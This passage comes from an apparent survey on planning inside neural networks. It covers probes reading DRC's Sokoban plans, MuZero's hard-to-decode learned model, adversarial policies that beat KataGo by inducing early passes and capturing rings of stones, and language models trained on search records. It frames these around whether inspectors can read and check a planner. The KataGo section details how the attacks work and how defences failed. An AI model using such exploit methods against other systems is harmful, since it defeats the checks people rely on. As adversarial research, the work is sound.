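Reading DRC's plan required a lot of preparation. Bush and colleagues had to guess which facts the network might store and then record 3,000 episodes to train their probes. For the 2025 study, researchers had to inspect every channel by hand, and many channels were shifted by a square or two relative to the board. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they cannot explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes its plan.

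Once researchers have done this work, they can read each new plan with little extra effort. In the 2024 study, a probe predicted at least 90 percent of box pushes 50 steps before they happened, on levels from the hardest set. The researchers labelled the training data with the moves the agent made, so they did not need to know the correct solution, which the Leela study required. An inspector who sees that DRC is about to seal a corridor could therefore stop it before the irreversible push.

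An inspector would still learn more from a saved search tree, because it keeps the rejected options and can be read without a probe. In DRC, a rejected route fades from memory as another replaces it, so the inspector would have to record every tick to recover the rejected routes. The remaining plan is a set of arrows with no reasons for choosing them, and some of the arrows are wrong. An early reading can also mislead, because the plan may change before the agent acts.

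Sokoban also makes this research unusually easy. The whole puzzle is visible, each action has a predictable result, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. A language model or a robot's network may store its plans in a form that researchers don't think to look for.

### Planning without imitation

The DRC results show that a network can learn to plan without imitating a search. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points and found the same mechanisms, so the finding does not depend on a single training run. It also does not depend entirely on recurrent memory, because the 2024 study also found a long-term plan in a network without it. That network builds the plan afresh from layer to layer at every step.

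However, DRC is an imperfect control for Leela. Its game, architecture and training all differ from Leela's, so the comparison cannot show whether copying a search makes planning more likely or changes its form. A better experiment would train the same network on the same game twice, once by copying a search and once without, and compare the plans inside the two versions. Guez and colleagues did train DRC networks to imitate an expert policy, but they compared how accurately the networks predicted the expert's moves and did not examine how the networks chose those moves.

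Even so, DRC is a reason not to assume that planning found inside a distilled policy was inherited, since the policy may have developed its own method. It also means that engineers cannot rule out planning just by avoiding search and demonstrations.

The label "model-free" describes what designers built into an agent and how they trained it, so it is poor evidence that the trained agent does not plan, especially if the agent has a memory and faces many different puzzles with irreversible mistakes. A simple model-free agent may still rely entirely on habits. To tell the difference, researchers need to test whether extra time improves the agent's choices, whether it adapts when they change the results of its actions, and whether editing a plan they find inside it changes its behavior.

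## MuZero: a planner whose plans are hard to read

The usual safety comparison assumes that people can read a planner's plans. AlphaGo Zero fits this assumption fairly well because its search applies the rules of Go, so every position in its tree is an ordinary board. MuZero runs almost the same search, but it isn't given the rules, so it searches in a model it learns from experience (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

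MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Planners had done poorly on Atari games, but MuZero beat the best earlier model-free program in 42 of 57 of them. Few practical tasks come with exact rules, so planners outside board games are more likely to resemble MuZero than AlphaGo Zero.

### Three learned functions

AlphaZero uses the rules to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves and to recognize the end of the game. MuZero replaces all of this with three functions that it learns together:

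$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far, such as recent frames of a video game, into a hidden state $s^0$, a block of numbers. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an imagined action $a^k$ and returns a predicted reward $r^k$ and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ gives a policy and a value for any hidden state, as AlphaGo Zero's network does for a board position.

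The search grows its tree as in AlphaGo Zero, except that each simulation ends by applying $g$ once to create a new hidden state and $f$ once to evaluate it. MuZero uses 50 simulations per search in Atari and 800 in board games.

To train the functions, the program takes a stretch of recorded play and feeds the actions into $g$ for $K = 5$ steps. It then reduces the loss

$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\,l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\,\right] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

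The three main loss terms compare the model's predictions with the reward $u$ that the agent received, the later result $z$ and the search's visit shares $\pi$. In Atari, $z$ is the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of the rest. Because the policy is trained to match $\pi$, it is again distilled from search. No term compares a hidden state with the real situation, and Schrittwieser and colleagues stress that a hidden state need not contain enough information to redraw the screen.

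### Reading one line of the tree

Suppose the delivery robot used MuZero, with a reward of −1 for each second and actions that last one second. With MuZero's Atari network, each hidden state would be a 6-by-6 grid with 256 numbers at every point. A search of 50 simulations at the garden gate might produce the following entries. The average value is the total reward from that step until the robot reaches the door.

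| Imagined step | Action | Visits | Predicted reward | Average value | Predicted situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ahead | 41 | −1 | −10.2 | 9,216 numbers |
| 2 | Ahead | 30 | −1 | −9.1 | 9,216 numbers |
| 3 | Ahead | 22 | −1 | −8.1 | 9,216 numbers |
| 1 (alternative) | Left, onto the path | 9 | −1 | −14.2 | 9,216 numbers |

An engineer can see that the planner ranks going straight ahead highest because it predicts an arrival about four seconds sooner. The engineer can't see where the model predicts the robot will be after three steps. With a map of the garden, the engineer could trace the moves and find that they end in the flower bed. But if a dog were asleep there, the map wouldn't show whether the model predicts that the dog will move, which the engineer would need to know.

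The hidden state might not represent the flowers. The robot's score has no term for them, so training does little to make the model record them unless they slow the robot down. Even a perfect method for reading the hidden states might therefore not reveal the flowers.

### Turning hidden states back into boards

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures. They used two board games, 9-by-9 Go and Gomoku, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong.

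In a decoded part of a MuZero search tree for Gomoku, the boards were clear for possible positions and blurred for impossible ones. In one branch a player put a stone on an occupied point, and in another White completed five in a row after Black had already won. Such branches exist because MuZero checks legality only for the first move of a simulation and keeps simulating after the game ends. White's late row had no effect on the value, which still favoured Black. In general, the values stayed accurate for about ten moves beyond the end of a game, so a branch can have a sensible value even when its board is nonsense.

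The pictures became less accurate the further ahead the model predicted. Decoded boards were reliable for a few moves and blurred by the twentieth, while the Atari pictures often lost small moving objects. In Breakout, the ball was missing even from the decoded picture of the current screen. The agent still scored about 359, compared with about 30 for a human tester, so its hidden state probably contained the ball's position in a form that the decoder could not reproduce.

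Training a decoder alongside the model also changes the model, because the training favours hidden states that are easy to turn into pictures. Guei and colleagues found that this had no consistent effect on playing strength. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, by Jessica Hamrick and colleagues at DeepMind, reports much the same result for a similar addition. Designers can therefore make such a planner easier to read with little loss of performance, but the pictures are only indirect evidence about a MuZero trained without a decoder.

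Researchers can also add a decoder after a model has been trained. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) trained a small one on the hidden states of finished models and recovered recognizable scenes. But those models had learned to predict their own future hidden states, which may preserve more of the scene than MuZero's training does.

A planner's predictions can be wrong even when they are easy to read. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested three other planning agents on simple control tasks. One of them, TD-MPC2, learned from images to swing a pole upright and balance it on a cart, but its predictions ten steps ahead explained only about 30 percent of the variation in the hidden states it later computed from the real images. Across the three agents, the hidden states recorded positions more accurately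 than speeds. An inspector might therefore learn where an agent expects an object to be but not how fast it expects the object to move.

### Actions unlike the agent's own

MuZero's model learns from games that the agent played, so it has little experience of actions the agent avoids. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured the effect in Cart Pole (balancing a pole), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and Breakout. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the rewards that the agent would really receive with those the model predicted:

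$$\text{error} = \left|\,\sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}u_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}r^k\,\right|$$

They computed this error for every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, then ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, less likely sequences had larger errors. Errors also grew with the length of the prediction, even for the agent's usual behaviour. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were very inaccurate when used to evaluate the better strategies that the agent learned later.

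He and colleagues then tested whether a search could find good actions in the model without guidance from the policy. They gave every action the same prior probability and replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model. The search worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the policy's guidance, the search did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. They concluded that the policy both speeds up the search and keeps it among actions whose outcomes the model can predict well.

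Hamrick and colleagues found a related weakness in the value function. They replaced MuZero's search with one that tries every action in turn and ignores the policy. Performance collapsed even when this search used the real game instead of the learned model, probably because the value estimates are poor for actions that the policy rarely takes.

MuZero is therefore less likely than a planner with exact rules to discover a strategy very different from those it usually follows. This makes it somewhat like the amortized agents that Millidge considered safer. But its predictions are least reliable for unusual plans, the ones an inspector would most want to check.

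### Removing the search after training

Hamrick and colleagues also measured how much MuZero's performance depends on search at different stages. On eight tasks, they trained versions that used search for only some purposes. In the table, 0 percent is the score of an untrained network and 100 percent is the score of the full program.

| Where the agent used deep search | Median score across tasks |
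|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes in training, but not at test time | 90.3% |
| Throughout training and at test time | 100% |

Search thus improves training by providing better targets and by leading the agent to more useful situations. A policy trained this way keeps about 90 percent of the full program's score in the median task when it acts without search, but the percentage varies widely between tasks.

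| Task | With search at test time | Policy alone | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero (Atari) | 29,917 points | 29,970 points | 100.3% |
| Minipacman (simplified Ms. Pac-Man) | 310 points | 300 points | 96.8% |
| Cheetah (make a simulated animal run) | 886 points | 840 points | 94.8% |
| Ms. Pac-Man (Atari) | 45,347 points | 41,960 points | 92.5% |
| Sokoban | 97% solved | 85% solved | 88.1% |
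| Humanoid (make a simulated person stand) | 788 points | 692 points | 87.7% |
| 9×9 Go, against a strong amateur program | 72% won | 40% won | 55.5% |
| Acrobot (balance a double pendulum) | 620 points | 203 points | 32.6% |

The percentage of its score that a policy keeps without search can understate the loss. In Sokoban the policy keeps 88 percent of the score but fails five times as many levels, 15 percent instead of 3 percent. The drop in Go corresponds to about 230 Elo points. AlphaGo Zero's network lost far more without its search, but the Go experiment here used a smaller board and a search of only 150 simulations.

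### When the policy is nearly enough

The policy may need little search in most of these tasks because they require little look-ahead. Hamrick and colleagues found that a search only two steps deep was enough to train a reasonable policy, even in Sokoban and Go. They suggest that many popular test environments do not require sophisticated reasoning.

Schrittwieser and colleagues found a similar contrast between Atari and Go. Across the Atari games, the policy alone played well, and the benefit of search levelled off at around 100 simulations. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches of up to ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as those used in training. The models learned for Atari are probably less accurate, which would also limit the benefit of longer searches.

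The need for search also depends on the network. The DRC agent solved almost all of its ordinary Sokoban levels without search, although its training was different. But the agents that He and colleagues trained did substantially better with search in all three games, including Breakout. A designer therefore cannot assume that a policy will keep 90 percent of its planner's performance on a new task.

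Even within one game, some situations need search much more than others. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to decide how long planners that knew the exact rules should search while the game continued. In Tetris, the network rarely chose the shortest search unless the board was nearly empty, and it chose longer searches on crowded boards. The planner scored 45.6 with this network, compared with 27.6 with the best fixed search time. A policy with a good average score may therefore do badly in the few situations where planning matters most.

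### What the policy leaves for an inspector

A deployed policy needs only $h$ and $f$. Without $g$ it can't simulate actions, so it produces no visit counts, no values for alternative actions and no predicted situations to decode. An inspector can still see the probability of each action and one value for the present situation.

Running without search removes less readable information from MuZero than from AlphaGo Zero, because AlphaGo Zero's search tree consists of ordinary boards and MuZero's was already partly unreadable. Losing the readable part still matters. At the garden gate, the engineer would see that the policy gives "ahead" a probability of perhaps 82 percent and predicts arrival in about ten seconds. The engineer would not see the next two moves, and so could no longer trace the route into the flower bed before the robot set off.

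An explicit search also doesn't necessarily make a planner easier to read than a policy. DRC has no search tree, but researchers could read its planned box pushes with simple probes.

If the engineers keep $g$, they can rerun the search on any recorded situation to see which futures the planner would have searched. This would be a useful check on a robot that has misbehaved, but it would explain the planner's choice rather than the policy's. In a task like Acrobot, where the policy scores only a third as much as the planner, the two must often act differently.

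## KataGo: a weakness shared by the policy and its search

Engineers who keep a planner after distilling it into a policy can use the planner to check that policy. The check fails when both make the same mistake. Researchers have found such a mistake in KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program that learns from its own searches, much as AlphaGo Zero did.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked the strongest KataGo network of the time. They estimated that the network plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it uses more than 128 simulations per move.

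### An opponent trained to find mistakes

Researchers trained a much smaller network, the adversary, to beat KataGo. It started from random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The adversary also used a tree search, which drew KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy output. It therefore had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, though it had no access to the weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo. As the adversary's win rate rose, it moved on to stronger versions, and then to versions with more search.

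The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed in reply and won on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, although its training took only 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's. After KataGo made the losing pass, its value output still put its chance of winning above 99.5 percent.

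This attack stopped working once KataGo used a small search of 32 simulations per move. This is probably because two passes end the game, so the search soon reaches a finished game, where the rules determine the result instead of the network.

### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, which found a more serious fault. In Go, connected stones form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it (its liberties). The adversary places a small group that looks lost and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it plays elsewhere and loses the ring and the game.

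The attack also works on KataGo without the passing restriction, even with very long searches.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

A search of 10 million simulations per move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, while the adversary used only 600 simulations per move. The adversary plays ordinary Go at a beginner's level, and one of the researchers, a novice, beat it. Its wins against KataGo therefore come from exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

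For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value output puts its chance of winning above 99 percent, and this estimate often drops only one move before the capture. David Wu, who developed KataGo, suspects that the network passes information about liberties along the stones of a group. In a ring, he thinks, it counts the same liberties several times because it cannot tell when the information has come full circle. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the ring by changing the colour of one stone, which broke the ring without changing the best move or which groups would survive. Many versions of KataGo rated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring causes the misjudgement, but it does not show that double counting is the reason.

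### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs trained in the style of AlphaZero. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

People can learn the method too. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) recounts how the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo in 2022. Pelrine, one of Wang's co-authors, had studied the adversary's games and used no computer help while playing. He won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since used the method against several more programs. Scientific American quotes Wu as calling strong Go programs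 "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### Why search helps but does not remove the fault

Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 simulations, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 simulations, it found a winning move in eight of them. However, the adversary can set deeper traps. In games against KataGo with 1,600 simulations, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after the last chance to prevent it. A version of the adversary trained against longer searches also beat KataGo with 10 million simulations, and in those wins the average was 8.4 moves. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move when given a billion.

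The search depends on the network's values until it reaches the capture. If the network rates every earlier position as an almost certain win for KataGo, all moves look about equally good, and the search divides its simulations roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities. If the policy gives each move leading to the capture a probability of 10 percent, about one simulation in 1,000 reaches a capture three moves away, but only one in 100 million reaches a capture eight moves away. Those few simulations must then outweigh all the others, which still predict a win.

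Training on such searches is unlikely to correct the fault, because both sides in self-play evaluate an endangered ring as safe, so neither favors moves that attack or defend it. A commenter on the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons arise naturally in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. The commenter thinks that judging them correctly would require a more complicated method, which training is unlikely to produce for such rare positions.

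### Defences that stopped only the known attacks

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary had stopped winning against KataGo playing with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half the computation of its original training. It won 47 percent of games against the improved KataGo running 4,096 simulations, still by capturing rings.

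*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences against newly trained adversaries. The first was longer training on ring positions, which later versions of KataGo had already received. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo against an adversary, then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. Convolutional networks build up a representation of the whole board from small neighbourhoods.

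| Defended program | New attack | Simulations per move | Games won by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to take one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions then forbids the recapture. Wu added examples of this attack and of the latest ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91 percent to zero, and the ring attack's from 65 percent to 3 percent. But a new adversary, trained with 9 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, soon found the attack with the larger ring.

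The nine rounds of training had a similar result. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained on, but new adversaries could still beat it. One won 81 percent of games when KataGo used 512 simulations but only 4 percent when it used 4,096, so the defence did make some attacks much less effective. The training also seems to have weakened KataGo's general play, since the original network won 66 percent of games against the final one with equal search. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, which limited the number of rounds.

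The transformer result makes it unlikely that the convolutional design is the main cause of the weakness. The transformer learned only from its own games, yet the original adversary, which had never played it before, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 simulations. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program faces only opponents with the same blind spots. Their experiment does not prove this, because the transformer also shared KataGo's input features and output layers, and a much deeper network might behave differently.

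They suggest training on a much wider range of attacks or against many different opponents. They did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, so their results do not show whether those networks have the same weakness.

### When the policy and the value disagree

AlphaZero's loss does not require the policy and value outputs to agree. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) studies the consequences in games small enough to check against exact solutions.

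AlphaZero learned to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but in about 4 percent of all legal positions, its value output predicted nearly the opposite of the true result. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never reached. In some of them, the policy chose a winning move while the value output predicted a loss. Search hid these errors because AlphaZero could play perfectly without reaching most of the positions.

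To find badly judged positions in Connect Four, the researchers made AlphaZero play the move its search rated least promising. In 100,000 games, they found more than 50,000 different late-game positions with large value errors.

To measure disagreement, they converted the values into a second policy:

$$\pi_v(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{v(s'_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s'_b)}}$$

Here $v(s'_a)$ is the predicted value of the position after move $a$, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The disagreement is the KL divergence from the move probabilities $\pi_p$ to $\pi_v$. When training games began from random legal positions, the large value errors almost disappeared, but the disagreement remained high.

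The formula may explain part of that result. If a position has one winning move and four losing ones, and the network values all five correctly, the formula gives the winning move a probability of only 0.65. A policy that always plays the winning move would have a disagreement score of 0.43, although both outputs are right. The value errors are therefore better evidence of a problem than the disagreement scores.

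Grupen and colleagues also changed the training so that the program sometimes chose moves using its value output and learned from rotated or reflected positions that it had valued inconsistently. In tic-tac-toe, these changes cut the number of the most serious value errors to about a seventh.

They suggest that such faults may contribute to failures like KataGo's. But in the ring positions, KataGo's policy does not respond to the threat and its value output predicts a win. Because the two outputs agree and are both wrong, comparing them would not reveal the danger.

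### Three sources of error

A distilled policy can make a mistake because it copied the planner's mistake, because it copied the planner imperfectly, or because both use the same faulty network. All three causes can produce the same wrong move, but each needs a different remedy.

| Source of the error | Would the planner make it too? | What would correct it | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the planner | Yes | A better score, model or search, followed by retraining | The Atari network that ignored divers in Seaquest |
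| Added by imperfect imitation | No | More accurate imitation, or search during play | Leela's forgotten puzzles |
| Shared through the network | Yes | Training on positions that expose the fault | KataGo's rings |

KataGo's early pass is probably the same kind of failure as Leela's forgotten puzzles. KataGo's training searches used far more than 32 simulations, so they would have given the policy the right target if such positions had come up in training.

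The ring attack is the best evidence that the policy and its search share an error. KataGo makes the same mistake with long searches as it does with the bare network, so the policy's imperfect imitation of search cannot fully explain it. Further training on ring positions stopped the known attacks without changing the basic search method, so the fault was mainly in what the network had learned.

The evidence does not show whether the error began in the policy or in the value output. Researchers could test this by combining the policy from before the extra training with the value output from after it, and then the reverse. If the search could save the ring with the corrected value output and the old policy, the old values would be the main obstacle. If it could not, the old policy would probably be keeping the search from examining the moves that matter.

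A planner is also less useful as a safety check when it shares the policy's errors. A short search solves many of the puzzles that Leela's network no longer solves alone, but a billion simulations did not reveal the danger to KataGo's rings. A second planner with its own network may not help either if it was trained similarly, since Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo have the same weakness. Stockfish would be a more independent check on the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained to copy it, because the transformer never influenced Stockfish's search. But Stockfish could still miss any mistake that the transformer had copied from it.

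## Language models trained on the results or the record of a search

In the cases so far, the distilled policies did not keep the search tree. A language model can keep some of it by learning to write out a search as text before it answers. The model writes one token (a word, number or symbol) at a time, with one forward pass for each, and every token becomes part of the input for the next. Writing out a long search therefore lets the model do much more computation than a single pass allows, and it produces text that people can read.

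### One maze, three kinds of training data

In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on records of A\*, a standard search for shortest routes. A\* keeps a list of squares it could examine next and picks the one with the lowest total of steps taken and steps remaining, which it estimates as if there were no walls.

Suppose a maze has nine squares, with walls marked #. The start is A and the goal is I.

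```
A B C
D # F
G # I
```

Every open square has a total of 4, so A\* may go down first and reach the dead end at G. Engineers could train a language model on this search in three ways.

| Training data | What the model learns to write | What a person can read later |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Right, right, down, down | A route to check against the maze |
| Scores over options | At A: right, 4 steps to the goal; down, 6 steps | That down is worse, but not why |
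| Record of the search | From A to D, from D to G, dead end; from A to B, then C, F and I. Answer: right, right, down, down | Which squares the model claims to have tried, and where a branch failed |

A model trained only on answers has to rule out D before it writes its first word, while a model trained on the record of the search can discover that D is a dead end as it writes. AlphaGo Zero's visit shares and ChessBench's move values are both scores over options, so the networks trained on them could not show the dead end in their output.

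### Scores, with and without a search on top

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.7 billion weights on chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex positions written as text. For each position, the model lists legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, then names the best one. For chess, Stockfish supplied the estimates and best moves used in training. Learning Stockfish's own choice of move also helped the model finish won games, whereas Ruoss and colleagues' student had needed Stockfish's help to finish them.

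The model also learned to write out the position that follows a move, so Schultz and colleagues could run a Monte Carlo tree search in which it supplied the moves, the values and the next positions, without a chess program to apply the rules. The model's estimated rating rose from 2923 without search to 2988 with 100 simulations and 3209 with 2,000. These ratings are on a computer-chess scale, and the versions with search would be too slow for that scale's time limits. In Connect Four, 100 simulations added 244 points.

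This planner learns its own model of the game, as MuZero does, but an inspector can read its search tree because every predicted position is text. In tests, the model wrote the correct next position every time on chess puzzles and 99.6 percent of the time on random boards that would never occur in a game.

In a second version, the model wrote out the search itself. Schultz and colleagues trained it further on small search trees written as text, and the prompt told it how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look. It played better with larger trees. In one position, it initially favoured a move to d6, but after following its three best moves one step further, it found the only winning move, a capture on g6.

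Schultz and colleagues built the training trees by scoring positions with Stockfish and expanding the five best moves, not by recording Stockfish's own search. A reader of the model's tree can therefore see which positions the model compared, but not the much larger search that produced the scores it learned from.

Adding search to a language model does not always help. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, found that a model using an AlphaZero-style search became less accurate on school mathematics and number puzzles as the search ran more simulations. Accuracy stopped falling when they changed how the search chose options to explore, without retraining the model.

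### Game searches as lessons in reasoning

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) used game searches to improve a language model's general reasoning. They trained a MuZero-style planner for each of four games: Connect Four, Domineering, a simplified Othello, and a cross between tic-tac-toe and chess. Each planner then played 100 games against itself, running 50 simulations per move. The games opened with up to eight random moves.

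A program replayed each search under the real rules, discarded records that did not match, and turned the rest into short texts. Each text gives the chosen move, at most one alternative, and at most one reply by the opponent. It mentions a win or loss only if the replay reached one. The visit counts and values helped determine what went into each text but do not appear in it.

One Connect Four example contains the claim that column 4 is better than column 7 and that the opponent can reply in column 1 without ending the game. The replay confirms that these moves are legal, but nothing in the text explains why column 4 is better. Most of the search is missing here too, although the text looks like an explanation.

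The full dataset had 15,600 examples. In four fifths of them, the task was to give a move. The rest were questions about the board, such as which moves were legal or what a square would contain after a move.

Molfetta and colleagues trained language models on this material in two ways. In the first, the model simply learned to imitate the text. In the second, called on-policy self-distillation, the model writes its own answer while a frozen copy of it, which can also see the search text, gives probabilities for each next token. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. The model therefore gets guidance on its own mistakes, which is also the advantage of labelling the situations that Guo and colleagues' Atari network reached by itself. As a control, Molfetta and colleagues repeated the second method with moves from a simple rule-following program that did not search.

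At test time, the models ran without search and saw no search results. The table shows how Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, performed on 15 unfamiliar games and six mathematics tests.

| Training | Games won | Legal moves | Mean mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 65.0% | 24.1 |
| Imitation of search texts | 20% | 34.9% | 30.3 |
| Self-distillation, rule-following program | 35% | 70.1% | 33.9 |
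| Self-distillation, search texts | 45% | 75.1% | 36.6 |

The gains are large, but most of them did not require a search. The rule-following program alone produced 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics and 20 of the 30 points gained in games. This model's win rates are all multiples of 5 percent, which suggests that it was tested on few games.

Stronger models gained less. When Qwen3-8B was allowed to reason in writing before answering, its mathematics score rose from 74.9 to 75.0 and its share of games won rose from 53.7 to 62.7 percent. Plain imitation cut the same model's share of legal moves from 100 to 30.6 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two sources of moves gave identical game results, and the average mathematics score fell slightly with both.

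Molfetta and colleagues also compared the trained student's moves with those of a fresh search, and found that the student won more often when it chose the moves the search preferred. They ran the same comparison on three commercial models but not on the student before training, so it is unclear whether distillation made the student agree with the search more often.

### Learning from dead ends

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether failed attempts are worth learning from. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 by adding 74 and 24 to get 98, adding 36 and 44 to get 80, and subtracting 80 from 98.

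Twelve simple search programs attempted 500,000 of these puzzles and solved 57 percent. One model was trained on the full records of these searches, including the failures, while another of the same size was trained only on correct solutions to the same puzzles. On new puzzles, the first model solved 51.3 percent and the second 25.7 percent, although the second had many more correct solutions in its training data.

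The search programs did slightly better on average than the model that learned from them, but their arithmetic was exact, while the model did its own and made about two mistakes per search. The model did not closely follow any one of the twelve programs.

Lehnert and colleagues found a similar advantage in mazes. Models trained on A\*'s search records found the best route more often than models trained only on answers, even when the answer-only models were several times larger and had ten times as many examples. In more than 90 percent of test mazes, the record-trained models exactly reproduced A\*'s record, which ran to thousands of tokens. *TSLM* (2026) reports that a model trained on whole search trees solved 91.5 percent of grids larger than those it was trained on, compared with 42.7 percent for Tree-of-Thought, in which an outside program directs the search and the model only suggests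 and judges steps.

### Losing track of the tree

A record that lists only moves can be hard to follow. In the small maze, it might read "down to D, down to G, right to B". The last step makes sense only if the reader realizes that the search has gone back to A.

In *LinTree*, Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) trained a small language model on the same searches written with and without parent pointers, labels that show which earlier position each step starts from. The tasks were stacking blocks, crossing a grid and solving Sokoban levels with two boxes. After the model learned to imitate the records, reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct and short searches. For comparison, an ordinary search program used the same model only to score possible steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

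| Task | Imitation, no pointers | Imitation, pointers | After reinforcement learning, no pointers | After reinforcement learning, pointers | Outside search program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 90.0 | 89.6 | 97.3 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Grid | 90.6 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Sokoban | 74.8 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 89.6 | 99.1 |

The outside program did better in Sokoban partly because it always computed the next position correctly. When Kang and colleagues prevented the model with pointers from writing illegal moves, it solved 98.9 percent of the Sokoban levels and needed about 55 steps, compared with about 64 for the outside program.

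In many of the remaining failures, the model wrote out a complete solution during its search but gave a different answer. This happened on 71 percent of the Sokoban levels that the trained model without pointers got wrong, and on 45 percent of those that the model with pointers got wrong. These failures resemble Leela's forgotten puzzles, except that here anyone can read the rejected solution without a probe.

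Search records can also become useless for training if they leave out rejected options. In the grid task, neither version learned to search properly until the records included attempts to walk into walls. Kang and colleagues think that without these entries, the order of the steps no longer matched the rule the search followed.

### Sampling in place of a tree

Gandhi and colleagues improved their model further with a method called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). The model writes a search for each training puzzle, and a program keeps the searches that contain a correct solution. The original model then trains on these searches, and the improved model writes the next batch.

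This is expert iteration with sampling in place of a tree. The expert is the model's own sampling combined with a program that checks the results. If a model solves a puzzle 5 percent of the time, 32 attempts will include at least one success with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$$

The successful attempts are better than the model's typical attempt, just as a tree search's choices are usually better than the policy's first choice. Three rounds of STaR raised accuracy on new puzzles by about 5 percentage points. The improved model and another that Gandhi and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning each solved about 36 percent of a set of training puzzles that the original search had failed to solve. They also solved about 4 percent of a set that none of the twelve programs could solve.

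STaR ignores failed attempts, but many forms of reinforcement learning also learn from them. Kang and colleagues used a method called GRPO, which makes several attempts at the same problem and compares their rewards:

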